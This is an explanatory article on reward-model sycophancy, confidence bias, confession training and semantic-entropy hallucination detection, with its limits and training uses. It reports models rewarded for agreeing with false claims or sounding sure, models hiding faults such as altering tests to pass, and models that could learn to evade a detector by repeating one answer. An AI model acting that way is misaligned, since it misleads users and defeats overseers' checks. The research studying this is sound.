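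Another test used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of 4,096 replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the chosen replies agreed with the user. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25 per cent, so in roughly half of the hardest cases the reward model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available. Crowd-workers without internet access usually preferred an explained correction to a reply that agreed with the user, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

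Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy. Under ordinary prompts, choosing replies with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of them. Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy, but the model was already sycophantic before that training began.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, weakens the broader claim that people generally reward agreement. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one in three large collections of human preferences. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had also studied, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

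But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether ratings reward agreement with a false claim therefore depends heavily on who gives the ratings and how. The study used a language model to classify which claims are valid and how each reply responds to them. The model's classifications matched those of a human majority on 92 per cent of 299 test items, so they may contain the same kind of error the study was designed to measure.

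Confident wording can also raise a reply's score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a stated confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of each reply and 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, even when people had rejected the reply. A model trained with such a reward can score higher by sounding sure, whether or not it has grounds for its answer.

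Leng and colleagues say that this worsens calibration, but their results are less clear. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell on four of six question sets when it answered directly, and on five of six when it reasoned first. The bias in the reward models is better established than its effect on trained models.

One of their remedies starts from *r*, the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, and compares it with *m*, a running average of recent rewards:

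adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average reward is 1, a reward of 1.5 becomes 1.9 when the model states 90 per cent confidence and 1.2 when it states 20 per cent. A reward of 0.5 becomes 0.1 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.8 at 20 per cent. The model therefore gains by expressing confidence in good answers and doubt in bad ones, and nobody has to supply the right answers.

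The reward model still scores the answers, however, so a confident falsehood that it rates highly earns a bonus. On one set of common-sense questions, this remedy cut Llama's calibration error from 17 percentage points under ordinary reinforcement learning to 5, so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely on average. Its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC unchanged at 0.58.

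Apart from the Meta study, this work used models that developers have long since replaced, so the rates are historical. Training still depends on the supervisor's judgement, and developers have tried several ways to improve that judgement or rely on it less.

### Better-equipped graders

The simplest improvement is to let the grader search the web. If searching let her correct 40 of her 50 mistakes, the truthful model would score 990, and the model that imitates her updated beliefs would score 1,000 while giving only ten wrong answers. That may be good enough for everyday trivia. But it only works if someone has published the answer, the grader finds it and the page is correct. A private person's birthday often isn't published, and she may find a popular misconception instead of the truth, because many pages repeat it.

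Another approach is to have an AI system help the grader. Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, described two such experiments in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, researchers trained a model to point out bugs that people had deliberately put into code written by ChatGPT. It found more of these bugs than ChatGPT did. People who read its criticisms were better on average at spotting faulty programs, but the difference could have been due to chance.

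Inserting a flaw into an answer provides a label even when nobody knows whether the original was right, because the altered version is probably worse. The method assumes that the flaws people insert resemble the ones models produce. That is doubtful for invented facts, since a person who changes a date may not choose the date a model would have made up.

The other experiment used school maths problems with known answers. One model tried to convince a small checking model of correct solutions, another tried to convince it of incorrect ones, and the checker learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem judged the solutions faster and more accurately. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, people's accuracy fell, so rewarding correctness alone can make solutions harder to check. After training with the checker, the model solved fewer problems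 than it was probably capable of, and the method needed the correct answers during training.

An AI grader can also introduce new biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using judge instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the values than when they suppressed them. The effect was small even though the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

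### From checkable questions to the rest

Developers can also train only on questions whose answers they can verify, and hope that the model will be truthful elsewhere. This avoids false labels, but the labels can't ensure that the model learns to give true answers in general. The direct translator and the human simulator, for instance, would do equally well on every question the developers could check.

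Researchers at OpenAI tested whether a model can become more accurate than its supervisor by using a small model as the supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. On a range of language tasks, the larger model was more accurate than the small one, though usually less accurate than when it was trained on correct labels. A model can therefore learn to avoid some of its supervisor's mistakes.

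The results were much weaker for predicting which of two replies people would prefer, which is what reward models do. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the larger model hardly outperformed its teacher on this task. Leike cautions that people differ from small models and could still usually judge a chatbot's replies at the time. The researchers could measure the improvement because they knew the correct labels. On questions where nobody knows the correct answer, a developer would see only that the model disagreed with its supervisor, not which was right.

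Training on checkable questions can even teach a model the wrong habit. Liang and colleagues trained a small model only on answerable problems with correct labels, and it then attempted nearly all the unanswerable ones.

### Rewarding a confession

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, describes a way to reward honesty separately from the answer. After answering, the model writes a "confession", an account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that guessed Kalai's birthday could keep any reward it received for the date and receive more by admitting the guess. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and reported that the model often admitted to faults its answers had concealed, and that training made its confessions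 modestly more honest.

The method removes one reason to hide a guess, but it assumes that a model can earn the reward more easily by admitting a fault than by denying it convincingly. It also needs a grader who can recognise an accurate confession. A grader can realistically do this when the record shows the fault, as when a model alters a test so that its program will pass. The record does not show that a date in a biography is wrong, so the grader needs to know the right date.

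Suppose the grader whose answer key has 50 mistakes also scored confessions. If a model reported no fault in its answer to one of those 50 questions, she would mark the confession as dishonest when the answer was true and as honest when it matched her own false answer. Even if her key were perfect, she could not confirm from it that a model that gave the right date was honest in admitting that it had guessed.

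## Detecting unsupported answers without labelled examples

A grader who doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday can't mark a model's answer right or wrong, but she can ask again. If the model answers 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, she knows, without an answer key, that at least two of the answers are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues built their detector, semantic entropy, on the same idea.

### The argument for a general detector

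Farquhar and colleagues wanted a detector that would work on new kinds of questions, for which people had not labelled any answers as right or wrong. A classifier trained on labelled answers learns patterns in those answers, and it works on new questions only if the same patterns hold. In their tests, such a classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. The biomedical probe of Cavus and colleagues had the same weakness. Labelling more answers would help, but some questions have no known right answer to check against.

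The remaining evidence is the model's own behaviour. If a model has no grounds for preferring one answer to another, its choice depends on the random seed, so a new seed will often produce a different answer. This is true of confabulations by definition, but for unsupported answers in general it is a claim about how models behave, and it is the claim the argument depends on most.

A program can measure how much the model's answers vary without knowing the right answer, because it only has to compare the model's answers with each other. But it must compare their meanings, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

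If all this holds, one program can flag suspect answers on any subject without labelled examples. But a model can also repeat a false answer, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

### From ten samples to one score

The model first answers the question ten times at temperature 1, using a different random seed for each answer. It also answers once at temperature 0.1, which makes it pick the most likely tokens nearly every time. This low-temperature response is the model's main answer, and a good score should predict whether it is wrong.

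A second language model then sorts the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The sorting model's prompt (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) also includes the question, because an answer like "Paris" doesn't assert anything on its own. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first answer in every existing cluster. An answer that matches none of them starts a new cluster.

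Next, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as answers get longer, so Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead. They rescale the cluster totals to add up to 1 and compute their entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*C*) ln *P*(*C*)

where *P*(*C*) is the rescaled probability of cluster *C*. Zhang and colleagues used the same formula to sort training questions, but applied it to answers instead of clusters of meaning.

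Token probabilities aren't available for some commercial models. For these, a discrete version sets *P*(*C*) to the share of samples in the cluster, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well. The table shows this version applied to invented answers about the target of sotorasib.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All ten mean KRAS G12C | 0 |
| Six KRAS G12C, three KRAS G12D, one EGFR | 0.90 |
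| Five different targets, two answers each | 1.61 |
| Ten different targets | 2.30 |

For the second row, the sum is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so the user would get the same warning whether the main answer was G12C or EGFR.

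A developer can rank questions by entropy and withhold the answers to the highest 20 per cent without marking any of them. Choosing a cut-off is harder, because someone has to mark a sample of the remaining answers to find out how many are wrong.

### Claims within a long answer

A biography makes many claims, and regenerating each sentence doesn't show which ones are unsupported. The model might write about the person's family one time and their profession the next, but this difference reflects only uncertainty about what to mention first.

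Farquhar and colleagues therefore have a language model split the biography into claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. The original model gives three short answers to each question. The program clusters each question's answers and the original claim by meaning, computes the discrete semantic entropy, and averages it over the six questions.

Suppose the claim is that a chemist studied in Leiden, and one of the questions asks where she studied. If the three new answers are all "Leiden", the entropy for that question is 0. If they are "Leiden", "Delft" and "Utrecht", then together with the original "Leiden" they form clusters of two, one and one, and the entropy is 1.04 nats. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigns the maximum entropy, because a model that declines when asked directly probably had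 little basis for the claim.

This method can avoid the difficulty that reinforcement learning has with long answers, because it scores each claim separately without anyone having to check it. But it takes 18 new answers per claim. The 21 biographies in the test contained 150 claims, so an average biography needed about 129 extra answers, plus writing the questions and comparing meanings. The questions also don't always address the claim properly, and Farquhar and colleagues identify writing them as the main source of errors.

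### The results in 2024

The main experiments tested six models on five question sets, making 30 combinations. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and simple mathematics. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting that an answer was wrong.

| Method | Uses marked answers? | AUROC |
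|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.790 |
| P(True), the model's own verdict on its answer | Yes, as examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy, which ignores meaning | No | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on activations | Yes | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. Its improvement of about 0.1 over naive entropy comes from comparing meanings instead of wordings.

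GPT-4's biographies of 21 people contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. The discrete version detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). But when each method's most suspect 20 per cent of claims were discarded, P(True)'s remaining claims were slightly more accurate. With so few people and false claims, the test was too small to settle such close comparisons.

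Farquhar and colleagues consider the scores a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the tests count every error, including consistent ones that the method can't detect. They also infer that confabulations were a main kind of error at the time, because semantic entropy outperformed classifiers that can in principle detect consistent errors too. This may not be true of newer models, since Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models get larger, while consistent ones do not.

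### Tests on newer models

Semantic entropy works about as well on small recent models as it did in 2024. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs on trivia of 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.84 for Qwen3 4B and 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B. On a harder set of medical questions, the scores were between 0.65 and 0.70.

The results for a larger commercial model are much worse. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 detection methods for the bank BNY. The table shows the AUROC of three on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The second method uses the same similarities between sampled answers as the first but doesn't sort the answers into clusters. The third, TopK, combines the model's uncertainty about each token with how much its confidence varies between samples.

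| Questions | Standard semantic entropy | Graded similarity, no clusters | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law knowledge | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous general questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
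| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Standard semantic entropy performed at or near chance on four of the seven question sets because the sampled answers often formed a single cluster, which gives an entropy of zero. Across the question sets, this happened for 39 to 99 per cent of the questions on which a model hallucinated.

The clustering method may partly explain why GPT-5.4 appears to repeat its mistakes. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers with similar enough embeddings rather than using two-way entailment. Li and Du point out that contradictory statements can have similar embeddings. For example, "The cheque is for $1,450" and "The cheque is for $1,540" would probably have almost identical embeddings.

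The second column supports this explanation for the cheques and the financial summaries. The graded score used the same embeddings and reached 0.774 on the cheques and 0.750 on the summaries, so the samples differed in ways that correlated with errors, and sorting them into clusters discarded those differences. On finance knowledge and reading comprehension, the graded score was also close to chance, so consistent errors are a more likely explanation there. Running the same test with two-way entailment would help distinguish between the two explanations.

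The sets were also small, with 30 to 200 questions each, and on every one the best method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method. These results show that the average of 0.790 doesn't automatically carry over to current models, but they don't establish how well a careful implementation would do.

### Errors that do not vary

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B hallucinated on general-knowledge questions, it produced ten identical responses in about 12 per cent of cases. Semantic entropy would also miss cases where all ten responses made the same error in different words.

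Some of these errors are misconceptions, but a model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in slightly different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob answers questions in a difficult test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The models then got some of the questions wrong, and between 10 and 40 per cent of those errors came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty (semantic entropy or token probabilities). *HACK* (2025), a study of the same kind of error, reports 9 to 43 per cent.

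These errors recurred across the two settings more often than chance would predict. When confidence was measured by semantic entropy, the sets of trivia questions that Llama got confidently wrong in each setting overlapped by 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size. The prompts were designed to cause mistakes, so the percentages don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

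Changing the question as well as the seed might catch errors that resampling alone misses. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, a model that was confidently wrong with the child's prompt was reliably right without it. Five samples from each version would form two clusters of five, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Rephrasing would be less useful for detecting a misconception that the model repeats however the question is worded.

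Training can also remove the variation that the detector needs. A model that splits its answers 60 to 40 between two possibilities has a semantic entropy of about 0.67 nats. If training that rewards only accuracy teaches it to always give the likelier answer, its semantic entropy falls to zero, even on questions it gets wrong.

Simhi and colleagues found that the chat version of Mistral 7B made a larger share of its errors with high certainty than the base version did. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token. About a fifth of the base version's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9.

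*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes fine-tuning the model on several differently worded versions of each answer and rewarding varied sets of answers over repetitive ones, in the hope that the model will vary its answers more when it is unsure. This gives up a main advantage of semantic entropy, which works without further training.

### Variation that does not indicate an error

Some questions have many right answers. A model asked to name a city in France could give ten different cities and get the maximum score of 2.30 nats, even though it has excellent grounds for each answer. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to separate this variation from variation caused by missing information, and they say that doing so would improve the method.

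Their clusters can also be too fine. When they asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered 1 October 1998, and the reference answer was 1998. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the two went into separate clusters and the program wrongly predicted a confabulation. If seven of ten samples gave the date and three gave the year, the entropy would be 0.61 nats, the same as if seven named one drug target and three named another.

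A less strict rule would fix this example but cause other mistakes. If one-way entailment were enough, "It targets KRAS" and "It targets KRAS G12D" would count as the same answer, even though the specific mutation is the detail that matters for sotorasib. Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule for biographies, where they accepted one-way entailment if neither answer contradicted the other.

Li and Du point out that the order of the samples can also affect the entropy. Suppose the sorting model treats attendance figures as equivalent if they differ by no more than 20. If the answers come in the order "about 300", "about 320", "about 340", the second joins the first, but the third doesn't match "about 300" and starts a new cluster, so the entropy is 0.64 nats. If "about 320" comes first, both of the others match it, so there is one cluster and the entropy is 0. Li and Du's alternative lets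 an answer belong partly to several clusters, and they report more stable results, especially with few samples.

It is unclear how well semantic entropy works when the prompt lacks the necessary information. A model asked for a dog's dose of prednisone might assume a different weight each time, so its answers would vary and the detector would flag them. But it might also assume a 10 kg dog every time and give consistent answers, which the detector would miss. The 2024 tests don't show which is more common, because Farquhar and colleagues left out the unanswerable questions in a later version of one of their question sets. They argued that such questions are designed to induce mistakes and don't cause confabulations in practice.

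### The cost of repeated sampling

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and the program then has to compare their meanings by checking entailment in both directions for each pair it compares. This takes 9 comparisons if all ten mean the same and 45 if they all differ.

Taking fewer samples saves money but misses more variation. If a model gives its main answer 90 per cent of the time, ten samples will all agree in 35 per cent of cases, and three samples in 73 per cent. Statistical corrections can estimate how many meanings the sampling missed. Pawar and colleagues tested one that includes a Good–Turing estimate, which is based on the meanings that occur only once among the samples. It hardly changed the scores on GPT-5.4. This is unsurprising, because when all ten answers fall in a single cluster, no meaning occurs only once.

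Another way to save computation is to train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations on a single answer. Kossen and colleagues introduced these semantic entropy probes in 2024, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Training them requires many sampled answers but no answer key. In the tests on Llama 3.2 3B, a probe had an AUROC of 0.72 on trivia, compared with 0.88 for the full method. On biomedical and medical questions, it was behind by only 0.04 and 0.06, which is close to the margin of error.

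Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, need neither repeated samples nor activations. They measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens at each step of one answer, and compare the average and the highest value with those for tokens in a reference collection of good answers:

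score = √(*F*(average) × *F*(highest))

Here *F* is the share of reference tokens with a value no higher than the given value. Suppose a model writes a sentence about someone's birthday. Its average uncertainty across the sentence is higher than that of 60 per cent of the reference tokens, and its uncertainty about the month is higher than that of 99 per cent. The score is then √(0.6 × 0.99), or 0.77. The average alone would have hidden the model's uncertainty about the month, because the other words were easy to predict.

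Across eight question sets and ten models, including GPT-4.1, this score performed about as well as methods that sample repeatedly. But it still requires some labelling, because someone has to pick out the good answers for the reference collection. Villani and colleagues also offer a version that uses all of a model's answers as the reference, which works if few of them are wrong. On hard questions, where half may be wrong, their guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. The score also doesn't help when the model is confident about every word of a false answer.

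### Mistakes in the marking

Semantic entropy doesn't need reference answers, but researchers need them to test how well it works. Many studies grade answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. A long correct answer can share only a small proportion of its words with a short reference, so these studies can misclassify it as a hallucination.

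*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares marking answers by ROUGE with marking them by a language model. The language model agreed much better with people on a sample of 200 answers. For a detector based on token probabilities, switching from ROUGE to the language model's marks reduced the AUROC on one question set from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy was the most stable of the six detectors. Its average AUROC over three question sets went from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral 7B. Farquhar and colleagues' headline result of 0.790 for semantic entropy doesn't depend on ROUGE, because they used GPT-4 to mark the answers.

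Both ways of marking answers in *The Illusion of Progress* have drawbacks for studying unsupported answers. The language model that marked answers could label them as refusals, but the study then counted refusals as hallucinations. A detector therefore loses credit for treating "I don't know" as safe, even though this is the right response from a model that can't answer the question.

Even a strong language model may apply the wrong standard when it judges answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish an answer that the reference fully supports from one that is merely true. If the reference is "1998" and a model answers "1 October 1998", the date is true, but the reference doesn't support the day. The researchers compared automatic marks on 900 answers with human judgements of whether each answer was true. GPT-5.4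 wrongly marked 144 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinations when told to look for support in the reference, but only 40 when told to look for contradictions and false details. Claude Opus 4.7 made far fewer such mistakes under the first instruction, so a judge's general ability doesn't determine how it interprets an ambiguous rule.

Valjakka and colleagues put Farquhar and colleagues' main results in the stricter category, because GPT-4 marked each answer on whether it meant the same as the reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues checked GPT-4's marks against human judgement. But as Valjakka and colleagues argue, agreement between raters doesn't show that the marks measure truth if all the raters are looking for a match with the reference answer.

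Mistakes in marking answers right or wrong can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.85, but a fifth of the answers marked wrong are ordinary right answers. The measured AUROC would then be 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.78. Mistakes that follow a pattern can instead inflate the score. ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong, so a detector that responds to length scores better than it should. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple measures of answer length sometimes matched or outperformed semantic entropy.

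### When detection is impossible

Detecting errors without labelled errors also faces a theoretical objection. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) imagine a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector knows the list but not which world is real. It sees only true statements, one at a time and in an order that an opponent chooses, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would produce a given statement. To succeed, it must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

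A detector given only true statements can provably identify unsupported answers if and only if a learner could work out from the same statements which world is real. Classic results on language learning show that the learner can't do this for most lists of possible worlds.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers that a television series has endless episodes. The series may be endless, or it may stop at some point. An opponent keeps telling the detector that episode 1 exists. The detector must eventually conclude that there is only one episode and that the model is hallucinating, because otherwise it would fail if the series really had only one episode. The opponent then reveals episode 2 and repeats the known episodes until the detector again concludes that the series has ended, then reveals episode 3. If this goes on for ever, the series is endless and the model was right, but the detector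 keeps wrongly concluding that it is hallucinating.

(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number. They say that no detector can succeed there, but one could, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals the number in question.)

Labelled errors remove the difficulty because once the detector learns that "episode 12 exists" is false, it only has to check whether the model would produce that statement. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is always possible if every statement eventually appears with a label marking it true or false. They take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback.

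The theorem doesn't rule out semantic entropy, because it treats a model as a set of possible statements and ignores how often the model produces each one. A detector in this framework can't observe that the model names G12C six times in ten and G12D three times, which is the evidence semantic entropy uses. Karbasi and colleagues allow for this when they describe detection from true examples as typically impossible "without additional assumptions or signals". Semantic entropy adds a signal, the variation between samples, and an assumption, that groundless answers tend to vary. Its task is also easier, because it only has to rank answers better than chance and can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

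But the extra signal disappears when the model gives the same false answer every time. A detector that has only true text for comparison is then back in the situation the theorem describes. The result therefore supports Farquhar and colleagues' decision to claim to detect only a subset of hallucinations, and it suggests that the method can't be extended to all errors without new information.

The positive half of the result offers little help with questions that nobody can answer. The proof relies on the list of labelled falsehoods eventually including one that the model produces, not on the detector generalising from known errors to new ones. People can only add a statement to that list if they know it is false.

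### Using agreement to train a model

A developer can attach a detector to a finished model and use it to withhold suspect answers, warn the user or start a web search. The model doesn't change, and the developer can adjust the cut-off for each use. But every question then requires the extra samples. Training the model to act on the same signal would let the developer do most of that sampling during training instead.

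One approach is to sample answers before training and teach the model to decline questions whose answers have high semantic entropy. This needs no answer key, but it gives all the answers to a question the same label. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, instead reward each answer separately. During reinforcement learning, the model gives ten answers to a question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". A program then groups answers that entail each other. An answer earns the reward if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group is smaller.

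In the invented samples about sotorasib, the six G12C answers would be rewarded for "sure", and the three G12D answers and the one EGFR answer for "unsure". Semantic entropy would give all ten the same score of 0.90.

This first reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so a model could get the full reward by giving the same wrong answer ten times and saying "sure". To prevent this, An and Xu add a second reward for matching the known right answer, so their method needs an answer key as well as semantic agreement.

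Llama 3 8B was trained on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and was also tested on three other sets. The table gives a combined score out of 100, which is high only if a model keeps most of its originally correct answers and declines most of the questions it originally got wrong. "Entropy labels" means that semantic entropy was used to choose which training questions the model should decline.

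| Training | ParaRel | Trivia | Google searches | Science exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, labels from an answer key (R-Tuning) | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning, entropy labels | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement, entropy labels | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Reinforcement, agreement and accuracy rewards | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

In the first two rows, entropy labels worked almost as well as labels from an answer key, except on science exams. For Qwen2.5 7B, they worked better on two of the four sets and worse on the other two. So a detector can supply useful training labels when there is no answer key.

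An and Xu's method had the best score on all three new sets, though not on ParaRel. But it lowered Llama's accuracy from 68 to 62 per cent on trivia, from 37 to 22 per cent on Google searches and from 65 to 52 per cent on science exams, apparently because "unsure" answers are not counted as correct. These comparisons also don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding agreement and how much from rewarding accuracy.

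A model trained against a detector may learn to avoid detection instead of becoming more truthful. An and Xu's accuracy reward guards against this only where someone knows the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had in mind questions without known answers, for which a developer would have to leave that reward out. The model could then lower its semantic entropy by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it was correct. For those questions, semantic entropy is safer as a check on a finished model than as a training signal.
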